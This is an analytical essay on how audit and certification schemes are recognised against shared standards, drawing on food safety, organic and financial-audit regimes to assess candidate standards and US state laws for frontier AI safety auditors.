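The Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) is the clearest example of judging audit schemes against a shared reference standard. It belongs to the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of retailers and manufacturers. Food companies once faced several audits of the same plant because each customer wanted a different certificate, and GFSI aims to let one certificate satisfy them all. It checks the owners of certification programmes, who set rules for the certifiers that audit the plants. GFSI does not certify anyone itself (GFSI, 2019).

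To apply to GFSI, a programme owner needs the backing of at least three companies that make, sell or serve food and are committed to using the programme. It also needs an accreditor that belongs to the international recognition arrangement, and should preferably have contracts with two accredited certifiers. GFSI (2024) requires the programme's certification process to follow either ISO/IEC 17065 or ISO/IEC 17021-1 with a food-specific supplement. GFSI thus relies on the accreditation system to check certifiers' general competence and concentrates on the programme.

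The benchmarking handbook from GFSI (2024) sets out the procedure, which should take no more than twelve months from the signing of a contract:

1. The programme owner compares its own rules with every GFSI requirement and cites the page and clause that meets each one.
2. A "benchmark leader" appointed by GFSI reviews this self-assessment and rates each item as aligned, partly aligned or not aligned.
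3. The benchmark leader visits the owner's main office for between one and a half and three days. The visit covers audit records from different certifiers and countries, the length of audits, and how the owner monitors its certifiers.
4. The owner explains the root cause of each failing and normally has 15 working days to send evidence that it has corrected it.
5. GFSI publishes the assessment for four weeks of public comment.
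6. GFSI's steering committee decides by consensus or, if it has to vote, by 75% of a quorum. An owner whose programme fails can appeal within 30 working days.

This process checks a programme's written text first and its practice second. A programme is recognised only if it meets "every single" requirement, according to Perishable News' *GLOBALG.A.P. Renews GFSI Recognition for Harmonized Produce Safety Standard*. Programmes can therefore differ in how they meet a requirement or how far they exceed it, but strength in one area does not make up for falling short in another. Strictly, GFSI tests whether each programme conforms to a benchmark, and two recognised programmes are equivalent because both have passed.

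Once a programme is recognised, the benchmark leader visits the office again every year and carries out two reviews of records, each covering at least five audits. The leader samples more audits if there are credible complaints or if five are too few to represent the programme. Programme owners must also report how many certificates they have issued, suspended and withdrawn. If an owner does not correct a failing in time, GFSI's senior technical manager and its director may start sanctions proceedings. An owner that loses its recognition through suspension must be benchmarked again to regain it.

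The process is weakest in its evidence of results. Benchmark leaders don't visit food plants as part of the routine steps, so an audit that missed an infestation would pass if its paperwork was tidy. The samples are also small. If 5% of a programme's audits were visibly defective, ten files chosen at random would include at least one of them only about 40% of the time. Benchmark leaders improve these odds by choosing files according to risk, but a bad certifier in a large programme could still operate for years before any of its files were chosen.

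The programme owner must approve the documents for GFSI's public consultation before anyone else sees them, so the consultation is less demanding than it sounds. The owner can hardly hide a failing from the steering committee this way, but it can influence how the failing is described to the public.

When GFSI issues a new version of its benchmark, every recognised programme must reapply within nine months. A shared standard creates this repeated work, but it also lets GFSI raise the minimum requirements for all programmes at once with each new version.

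### Organic food: from equivalence to compliance

The EU used equivalence for organic imports and then partly gave it up. Under Regulation 834/2007, the European Commission could recognise a foreign country's organic rules as equivalent to the EU's. It could also recognise individual certifiers, called control bodies, that worked in other countries under their own standards, if it judged those standards equivalent. The Commission therefore had to supervise many standards, and two certifiers in the same country could apply different ones to neighbouring farms.

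The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/848* (2018) ended recognition through equivalence for control bodies, which must now certify foreign farms against the EU's own rules. After a vote by a committee of member states' representatives, the Commission decides which control bodies are competent and puts them on a public list. It added names in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1748* (2024) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/882* (2025), and it can withdraw recognition by the same procedure.

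Countries can now obtain equivalence only through a trade agreement with the EU, as IEU Monitoring notes. Countries recognised under the old law keep their status for a transitional period. They must report to the Commission by 31 March each year on how they enforce their controls, and the Commission uses these reports and other information to review their recognition.

One reason for the change was competition. A document from the Council of the European Union refers to ensuring fair competition between products that fully comply with EU rules and products that meet equivalent ones. Both carry the same claim in shops, so if the equivalent rules are cheaper to follow, a farmer who complies fully loses sales to one who follows the equivalent rules, and shoppers can't tell the difference. Another reason was that supervision is easier when certifiers apply one known standard, because the supervisor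 doesn't first have to decide whether each certifier's own standard is good enough.

The move has drawbacks, however. Codex Alimentarius observes that countries' rules differ partly because their hazards and histories differ, and a farm in the tropics must now follow requirements that legislators wrote with European farms in mind. Compliance also does not guarantee honest inspection, because certifiers who can no longer write an easier standard can still enforce a strict one leniently.

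The second kind of leniency had already caused problems. From January 2022 the Commission stopped accepting five certifiers of Indian organic products, after repeated discoveries of ethylene oxide, a fumigant banned in EU food, in sesame and other goods. India's organic rules did not permit the fumigant either, so a clause-by-clause comparison of the two sets of rules would not have revealed the problem. The Commission learned of it from evidence of results, in this case tests of the food.

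### Financial auditors: judging the overseer

The EU also decides whether other countries supervise their financial auditors well enough. Under Directive 2006/43/EC, an audit firm from outside the EU must register with a member state's regulator if it audits a foreign company whose shares or bonds trade on a regulated market in that state. The regulator then oversees the firm, reviews the quality of its work and can penalise it. A member state may waive or modify these requirements, on the basis of reciprocity, if the firm's home country has equivalent systems for all three tasks. The Commission assesses equivalence together with the member states so that the 27 regulators do not reach different conclusions.

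Here, unlike in the food and organic cases, the Commission examines the body that oversees the audit firm. It does not examine the firm's audits, and mostly does not examine the standards the firm applies to a set of accounts. This saves a lot of work, because one decision covers every registered auditor in a country, but a mistake also affects all of them.

In January 2011 the Commission found ten countries' systems equivalent, among them Australia, Canada, China, Japan and the United States. It gave auditors from a further group of countries a transitional period while it assessed their systems. The finding for the United States ran only until July 2013. The Commission renewed it in 2013 and 2016, each time with a new end date, because it wanted each side eventually to rely on the other's inspections, which the United States did not yet fully do. American law requires foreign firms that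 audit US-listed companies to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects them itself, though it can give some weight to a home regulator's work. An end date lets the Commission end recognition by not renewing it, instead of having to make a case for repealing an open-ended decision and face the diplomatic consequences.

A country can meet one body's test for equivalence while failing another's, as China did. The Commission asked whether China's authorities supervised auditors under an equivalent system, and it accepted the Chinese system in 2011. The American board wanted to see the audit files for itself. In December 2021, a decade after the Commission's decision, the board determined that it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong because of positions the Chinese authorities had taken. It lifted that determination a year later,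 after its inspectors had gained access.

### Do recognised schemes compete by being lenient?

Critics of equivalence argue that it lowers standards over time. Demanding schemes, like careful auditors, lose business when a laxer rival is accepted for the same purposes, so they eventually relax their rules and the minimum becomes the norm. A regulator may even speed this up by announcing that all recognised schemes are equally acceptable, because clients then see no benefit in choosing a stricter one.

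The argument assumes that clients care only about acceptance and that the people who rely on certificates can't tell a strict scheme from a lax one, but neither assumption always holds. A supermarket whose name is on the packet has reason to worry about a lenient scheme, and may insist on a stricter one or send its own inspectors. GFSI's requirement that three food companies commit to using a programme gives such buyers some influence at the start. But those companies may include manufacturers whose own plants the programme will certify, and who therefore have an interest in leniency.

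The evidence supports parts of the objection. The EU considered competition between equivalent and fully compliant organic products a serious enough problem to legislate on, and the case of the Indian certifiers shows that lenient enforcement is a real risk. Neither case proves that schemes converge on the minimum. Proving that would require following several recognised schemes over time and finding that the stricter ones relaxed their rules or lost clients. GFSI is well placed to investigate because it collects figures on suspended and withdrawn certificates from every programme. If a programme almost never suspends a certificate, either its clients comply unusually well or its checks are lax, and a review of its audits could establish which.

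Trade in food suggests that recognition can also be too strict. Governments there have, if anything, been too reluctant to grant it, with 36 decisions in almost three decades. A health ministry that admits dangerous food takes the blame, while its exporting partner gets most of the benefit of recognition, so the ministry is inclined to refuse. Domestic producers who dislike foreign competition will encourage it to do so. An industry body set up to reduce duplicate audits, by contrast, gains from saying yes. The incentives of the body that decides are therefore a good place to start when judging how strict a recognition system is likely to be.

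Defenders of equivalence have three replies, and each meets part of the objection. The first is that a floor limits how far standards can fall. Schemes can still gather at the floor, but this matters less if the floor is high enough to be safe and the owner of the reference standard keeps raising it. A floor offers less protection when the owner sets it at what the weakest existing member can manage, to avoid losing any members.

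Surveillance works against lenient enforcement if someone checks results as well as files. The UK has tried a version of this with animal feed. Its regulators used data from private assurance schemes to decide where to inspect, and FAO's *Voluntary third-party assurance adding value to National Food Control Systems* reports an 83% reduction in official inspections, alongside record investment in interventions at higher-risk premises. The 83% figure measures how far the regulators relied on the schemes, and does not by itself show whether feed became safer. But the state kept its own inspectors and could still send them to a site that a private auditor had approved. An assessment tool from the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), based on Codex principles from 2021, also allows for adjusting this reliance, so businesses in robust schemes may receive fewer official inspections and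 poor performers may receive more.

Expiry dates make the judge look again and put the burden on the scheme that wants to stay recognised, but they work only if the judge is prepared to let recognition lapse. The EU's record under its organic rules is discouraging. Recognition of equivalent countries was due to end on 31 December 2025. According to recitals reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU postponed this by a year because of the pandemic, to give countries time to negotiate agreements or bring their farmers into full compliance. A 2025 proposal would postpone it for another ten years, to the end of 2036, because talks were still going on and a lapse would disrupt trade. Certifiers had until the end of 2024 to switch to compliance, but the Soil Association reported that December that the EU had allowed them to keep issuing certificates on the old basis until October 2025.

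Each extension was reasonable on its own, since importers had contracts and farmers had crops in the ground. Once an industry depends on the recognition, extending almost any expiry date will be reasonable, and everyone involved knows it. An end date is credible only if the regulator has a fallback it is willing to use, such as a narrower scope, more frequent official inspections or a short extension available only to schemes with good results.

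## What common standard could AI safety auditors be measured against?

Frontier AI has no agreed reference standard for auditors, but several existing documents could each supply part of one. Some have good rules for auditors but few for testing models, while others have the reverse.

### What the standard has to settle

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop its model from helping a novice make a biological weapon. An audit standard has to specify what the auditor examines, which might include the model, the safeguards around it, and the versions that staff and selected customers use. It also has to specify which tests the auditor runs and how hard the auditor must try to break the safeguards. It needs rules on who may do the audit, in this case a team with at least one biologist and nobody who owns shares in the company. It has to set the auditor's level of access, because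 nobody can judge what a safeguard adds without trying the model with the safeguard switched off. Finally, it must require the report to state how confident the auditor is and what the developer refused to show.

A standard for developers gives auditors little guidance on how to check compliance. It might require a developer to test for dangerous biological capabilities before release. One auditor could confirm this in an afternoon by reading the test records, while another could spend two months repeating the tests. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise sets out what developers should do.

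ISO and IEC have separate standards for organisations that develop, provide or use AI and for the bodies that audit those organisations. They published the first, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023 and the second, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025.

### Eight principles and four levels

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest proposal for frontier AI, setting out eight principles. Audits should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors should examine the whole company, state their level of assurance, and have deep access without exposing the developer's secrets. Their conclusions should lapse when the facts behind them change. They should be independent experts, use methods that another auditor could reproduce, and write reports that clearly explain the audit's scope and reasoning.

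Assessing the whole company is meant to prevent "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and readers apply the finding to all of it. The auditor may test the flagship product but not a riskier internal model, or the company may loosen a filter after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous once connected. A company may also protect its public service well but store its model weights insecurely, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

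The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rule out more of these errors at each step.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
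| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs; computing records; safety documents; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any process or decision; constant monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception sophisticated enough to corrupt the monitoring |
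| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. AAL-3 requires someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

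The level describes the auditor's confidence and is not a grade for safety. An AAL-3 report could conclude, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost around $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these estimates are very uncertain.

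### Why level 1 for everyone and level 2 for the leaders?

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI because it matches the best current practice, so auditors can do it now. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, where mistakes would do more harm and an audit limited to one product would leave out more of the company. That group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. When they wrote in January 2026, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

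AAL-2 was expected to become possible by mid-2026 if the industry invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which began in October, looks closest to AAL-2 on its published terms. To reach that level, METR would also have to repeat some of Anthropic's evaluations and confirm that the models it examines are the ones in use. OpenAI's agreements fall short because none of the four evaluators checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

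This baseline reflects what auditors can do more than how much assurance the risks demand. A manufacturer that lied to its auditors as PIP did could pass at AAL-1 and probably at AAL-2, because both levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. The baseline is a sensible place to start, but a law that adopted it permanently would rely on the honesty of the companies it regulates.

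### Who would check the auditors?

An assurance level is of little use unless someone can challenge an auditor who claims it wrongly. The proposed "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit with government-approved standards. It would set minimum requirements, inspect audits, publish analysis of the market, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. As a non-profit, it could pay more than the civil service, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Its most thorough check would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

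Brundage and colleagues try to protect this body from capture. Its board would include many people from outside both the AI industry and the auditing profession, its funding would come from several sources, and more than one government could appoint and remove board members.

One proposal is a separate accreditation programme for auditors. A basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity or information security. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would let academics contribute while the profession is small.

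The weak point is the proposal that the "AI evaluation ecosystem" set up this programme. ISO/IEC 17011 requires an accreditor to be independent of the bodies it assesses, and evaluators who accredit one another would lack that independence. The arrangement might do for a year or two while legislators create the oversight body, but it would be hard to defend after that.

### A certificate for the management system

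ISO/IEC 42001 has the advantage that certifiers already use it. It covers an organisation's AI management system, which ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* describes as policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI responsibly. A certificate is therefore weak evidence of how any particular model behaves. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a company with excellent governance documents whose hiring model produces biased results.

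ISO/IEC 42006 is more relevant to recognising auditors. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC (2025) states that accreditation bodies and peer assessors can use it as their criteria. It therefore fits the existing system of mutual recognition without requiring a new institution.

ISO/IEC 42006 has strict independence rules for certifiers. Its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) barred them from selling clients consultancy on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out clients' internal audits, even under another name. NABCB, India's accreditor of certification bodies, already includes the standard's ban on recommending specific solutions to clients in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026).

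The competence rules are looser. The draft listed what auditors must know about, including AI techniques, legal obligations and the client's products, but left each certifier to decide how deep that knowledge must go. An accreditor can reject requirements that are too weak, provided its assessors can recognise them. The draft also required certifiers to hold insurance in proportion to their clients' turnover, which could be a serious obstacle for a small nonprofit auditing a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

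ISO/IEC 42001 audits are short. According to Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, an audit firm's guide to the rules, a client with 126 to 175 people working on AI needs 17.5 auditor days if it has several roles, such as both developing and using AI. Three auditors could finish that in about six working days. That may be enough time to audit a management system, but an AAL-1 audit of a single model takes weeks.

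ISO (2025) notes that a certification scheme for AI products can include this management-system audit. For frontier AI, certifiers could audit the developer's organisation under ISO/IEC 42006, while specialists assess the models under a different standard.

### What accountants can contribute

Accountants already have a general standard, ISAE 3000, for giving an independent opinion on matters other than past financial figures. It comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Brown, who writes for the AI audit firm BABL AI, argues that AI needs new criteria and technical methods, but that inventing a new assurance profession would waste effort.

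ISAE 3000 distinguishes five roles in an audit. One party is responsible for the thing under examination, and either that party or an outside expert measures it. An engaging party commissions the work, a practitioner gives an independent conclusion, and the intended users rely on that conclusion. In an "attestation" engagement, the practitioner checks somebody else's measurement, much as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. In a "direct" engagement, the practitioner does the measuring, as an evaluator does when it tests a model.

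The practitioner can give reasonable assurance, by stating a positive opinion, or limited assurance, by stating only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-1, which gives limited assurance, the auditor "found no evidence" after three weeks of testing that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A hurried reader could easily mistake that for a finding that the system can't.

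Under ISAE 3000 an auditor also needs suitable criteria, meaning ones that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The model is safe" would fail this test. A claim that a safeguard blocks at least 99% of a specified set of attacks might pass, if there were good reason to think the set represented what real attackers do. Recognised bodies have published criteria for financial statements, but most AI auditors must write their own and show that those criteria are suitable.

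The EU has tried this approach on a large scale. Brown reports that the European Commission modelled its audits of very large online platforms on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. Large accounting firms could handle questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They struggled to assess how the platforms' algorithms behaved, because few criteria existed and each firm had to develop its own. BABL AI lobbied for ISAE 3000, so Brown's conclusion that the framework worked should be treated with some caution. His account of the technical difficulties is easier to believe because it is unflattering to his own profession.

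Another problem is that an AI model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 independent attempts, an auditor who tries 1,000 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing one. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 attempts. ISAE 3000 requires sufficient appropriate evidence, but Brown says the field has not yet settled what that means for systems like these.

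### How evaluators and developers describe the work

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes three ways for an outside assessor to confirm a developer's conclusions. The assessor can repeat important tests, especially when a result falls just below a danger threshold. They can check whether a test measures the right thing, since a model may know a lot of microbiology without being able to help anyone build a weapon. Or they can trace the argument from the test results to the decision to release the model, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

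A standard-setter could borrow much of this. But the Frontier Model Forum says it is describing its members' practices, not prescribing standards. It also has developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to produce meaningful results, which lets the company under examination decide the timing and depth of the assessment. A reference standard should fix both.

AI safety auditors could be measured in part against AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators choose their own methods, but they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and their payment must not depend on the results. They must also disclose who carried out each assessment, its scope, and any limits on access or publication. These rules would make evaluations easier to compare, but they would not show whether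 an evaluator was good at finding dangerous capabilities.

The US government has supplied more material for audit criteria than rules for auditors. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, and does not set qualifications for auditors. CAISI, which is part of NIST, tests models itself. In 2024 another agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommended creating auditor certifications and ways for regulators to recognise them. The recommendation, which appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), says that NIST and others were still developing the necessary technical standards, and that in the meantime auditors should show their work so that others can evaluate it.

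### A scheme that tests the product

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up. Sensiba, which audits under the scheme, says that an accredited auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it is certified. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which is more often than ISO and IEC could update theirs.

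The scheme has also attracted established certifiers. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the part of the audit that covers a client's policies and operational controls. Schellman describes itself as the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor and the first certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the American accreditor ANAB.

However, AIUC has several roles in certification. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it helps the client fix any gaps and then runs the adversarial tests, after which an independent auditor decides whether the client meets the standard. AIUC also owns the standard and accredits the auditors, whom the clients choose. A certifier working under ISO/IEC 42006 could not advise a client on its AI systems and then certify them. AIUC does leave the final decision to a separate firm, but that firm relies on AIUC's test results and needs AIUC's approval to keep doing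 these audits.

AIUC-1 also serves a different customer, the business deciding whether to trust a particular agent. Its audits do not cover how a frontier developer trains its models or protects their weights, but its quarterly updates and mandatory testing would still be worth copying.

| Candidate | Object | Competence | Independence | Access | Model testing | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
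| AI Assurance Levels (Brundage and colleagues) | One system at AAL-1, widening to the whole company | Proposed accreditation with specialities | Stricter at higher levels | Specified for each level | At every level | Summary of scope, level and conclusions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 with 42006 | AI management system | Certifier sets the depth for listed subjects | No consultancy or internal audits for clients | Mainly documents and staff | Not its purpose | Certificate |
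| ISAE 3000 | Any claim with suitable criteria | Assurance skills plus relevant expertise | Professional ethics rules | Whatever the conclusion needs | If the criteria call for it | Report to intended users |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Developer's tests and safety arguments | Describes useful expertise | Expects independent judgement | Developer largely decides | Repeat tests and new ones | No binding rule |
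| AIUC-1 | A deployed AI agent | AIUC accredits auditors | Separate auditor, but AIUC has several roles | Code, configuration and logs | Thousands of adversarial prompts | Certificate |

A workable reference standard could take its independence rules from ISO/IEC 42006 and the form of its conclusions from ISAE 3000. The assurance levels could set how much access auditors get and how long an audit lasts. None of the candidates includes agreed criteria for judging whether a frontier model is dangerous, and those criteria will take the longest to write.

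### One floor or several levels?

With a single floor, a regulator only has to check whether each audit scheme meets it. This is cheap to run and easy to explain, but someone has to decide where to set the floor. A floor at AAL-1 would accept audits that rely mostly on what the developer tells the auditor. A floor at AAL-2 might leave too few qualified auditors, and developers with modest systems would pay for more scrutiny than they need.

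Graded levels let a law require more of some developers than of others, and let an insurer see which audit was deeper. But an audit may not fit neatly into one level. An evaluator might have AAL-2 access for three weeks, which is the duration of AAL-1. The weakest element should then determine the level, since otherwise auditors will advertise the level of their strongest element. Brundage and colleagues call their levels preliminary sketches and want further policy research to define them more rigorously.

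A single level for a whole company could also mislead, because the auditor might have spent months testing for biological risks but only read the documents on information security. Stating a level for each conclusion would be clumsier, but readers would know which findings to rely on.

Brundage and colleagues would accept lighter independence rules at AAL-1, even though auditors see least at that level and readers depend most on their good faith. It would be better to apply the same minimum rules on conflicts of interest and honest reporting at every level, and to vary only the depth of the work.

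### Is it too early to recognise anyone?

California's Assembly Bill 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out any audit that state law demands. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected that the state would be imposing audits before comprehensive standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight existed. They predicted costly and inconsistent audits that would damage trust in AI and in auditing. The state's Board of Accountancy also expected inconsistency in who performed the audits and how.

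The bill sets minimum rules on transparency, confidentiality and ethics. It neither mandates audits nor prescribes how to carry them out, as an analysis for the California Assembly had explained before these groups came out against it, so the charge of imposing audits was wrong. An auditor could have no financial interest in the audited company apart from the audit fee, and could not take a job there for 12 months afterwards. The auditor would have to keep records for ten years and could not knowingly misrepresent anything material in a report. According to CalMatters, a later version would let the agency investigate violations, remove auditors from the register and refer them to the Attorney General.

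None of these rules depends on a mature science of AI evaluation. An official can check whether an auditor owns shares in a developer without knowing how to measure biological risk. The Business Software Alliance, another opponent of the bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the field lacked a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct. This gap is real, and the bill would partly fill it.

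The business groups have a stronger case about technical quality. The July 2025 version of the bill directs auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards", but none exist for tests of dangerous capabilities. Auditors would also have to publish their procedures and provide evidence that these work, but the agency would not need to judge that evidence before enrolling them. A developer could then describe its auditor as registered with the state of California, and many readers would assume the state had checked the auditor's ability.

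Waiting for complete standards would not solve this, because auditors need to try out criteria on real companies before anyone knows which ones work. In the meantime, developers would go on negotiating terms with auditors in private. In Europe's platform audits, auditors handled procedural questions reasonably well and technical ones poorly, which suggests that an early start on AI safety audits would bring similar results. A regulator could therefore recognise auditors now for their conduct, relevant qualifications and ability to check procedures, and say publicly that it has not assessed their technical judgement. It could extend recognition to biological or cyber risks, one field at a time, as auditors show in trials with known answers that they can identify the risks present.

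## Whose audits do US laws accept?

Illinois and California have both passed laws on AI auditing without waiting for technical standards. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo an audit every year, but it lets them choose the auditor and doesn't assign anyone to approve the choice. California will keep a register of AI auditors and designate some of them as experts, but it doesn't require frontier developers to hire one. Congress has neither required audits nor set up a register of auditors.

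### Illinois: compulsory audits, unapproved auditors

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, section 10 requires each of them to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company assesses and controls catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people.

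Section 10(d) adds the audit. Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, the company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10. The act sets four conditions for the auditor:

- It must work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".
- It must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
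- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results.

The act does not define "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase American accountants use for their rules on auditing financial statements. Those rules are of little help in assessing biological risk. An auditor could reasonably take the phrase to include a general assurance standard such as ISAE 3000, or could rely on "best practices", which in frontier AI largely means what the leading evaluators and developers already do.

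The competence condition favours partnerships. An accounting firm already follows auditing standards but has few AI safety specialists, so it can contract with outside ones. A specialist evaluator such as METR has the technical staff but would have to argue that it follows generally accepted auditing standards. The act names no accreditor or qualification, so in either case the developer first decides whether the auditor is competent, and a court might decide later.

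The rule on financial interests covers only those "in the other party". Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic, but this is not obviously such an interest, so Accenture might be able to audit Anthropic under this rule.

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, and may require the auditor to read the material on its premises. The act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of models, and sets no minimum length for the audit. An auditor who decided that a week of reading was enough could claim to have complied.

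The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also name the audit staff, disclose conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If two audits both found substantial compliance, an insurer might then be able to tell a superficial one from a thorough one, unless the developer had redacted the relevant details. The developer may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Officials may ask to see the report, but the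 act entitles them only to a redacted version.

The audit mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of model weights and the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, but the act leaves the company to set those thresholds. A clean report therefore means that the company followed its framework, and readers would still need to assess whether the framework was adequate.

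If a developer fails to get the required audit, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately deep audit to cost about $1 million, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for one. The act sets no penalty for careless auditors and gives nobody the power to bar them from future audits.

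### When would a federal regime count in Illinois?

Section 17 lets a developer comply with the Illinois act by complying with a federal one. The emergency management agency, in consultation with the Attorney General, designates federal laws, regulations or guidance documents for this purpose. The act lists four conditions:

1. The federal document sets requirements for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those of Illinois.
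2. It does not need to require developers to send those reports to Illinois.
3. Its intention is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act.
4. It requires large frontier developers to undergo independent third-party audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, under requirements substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those of Illinois.

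Illinois would be recognising a regime, since its officials would compare federal rules with their own and never have to consider an individual auditor. If a federal law allowed any licensed accountant to audit a frontier developer, and Illinois designated that law, Illinois would accept an audit by any licensed accountant. Section 17 covers only federal documents, so the agency cannot designate California's laws or the EU's. An auditor can still produce one report for several jurisdictions if the report meets the rules of each.

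The condition on audits is the hardest to meet. The act requires the agency to designate "one or more" federal documents, but no federal law yet requires frontier developers to undergo independent audits, so the agency has nothing suitable to designate. NIST's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary and cannot require an audit. The condition is also slightly stricter than Illinois's requirements for its own auditors. A federal audit must examine incident reporting, while the Illinois duty to report incidents is in section 15, which the audit does not cover. An Illinois auditor examines incidents only when reviewing the part of the developer's framework on identifying and responding to them.

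The act does not define "substantially equivalent". Illinois sets no minimum length or testing requirements for an audit, so a federal regime could match its rules with quite shallow audits. The agency can also settle most of the comparison by reading the federal text. Section 17 does not require it to look at completed federal audits or find out how often they miss something. The agency must update its guidance if a designated document stops meeting the conditions, but it has no fixed date for checking.

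Illinois can still enforce the arrangement. A developer that wants to use a designated federal regime must declare this to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as compliant only to the extent that it meets the federal requirements, and any failure to meet them violates the Illinois act. The Illinois Attorney General could therefore sue over a skipped federal audit even if the federal government did nothing. This safeguard is sensible because federal enforcement could weaken without any change to the rules.

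### California's independent verification organisations

California started by providing for independent verification organisations (IVOs), AI auditors that the state designates as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September 2026. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop application requirements and designation criteria. Nine days after Newsom approved the law, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline forward to 1 May 2027. Both dates are for publishing the criteria, and neither document sets a date for designating the first IVO.

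An applicant will have to describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and supply documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess risks, has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. As in Illinois, an IVO may accept payment from those companies, but not on terms that depend on its findings.

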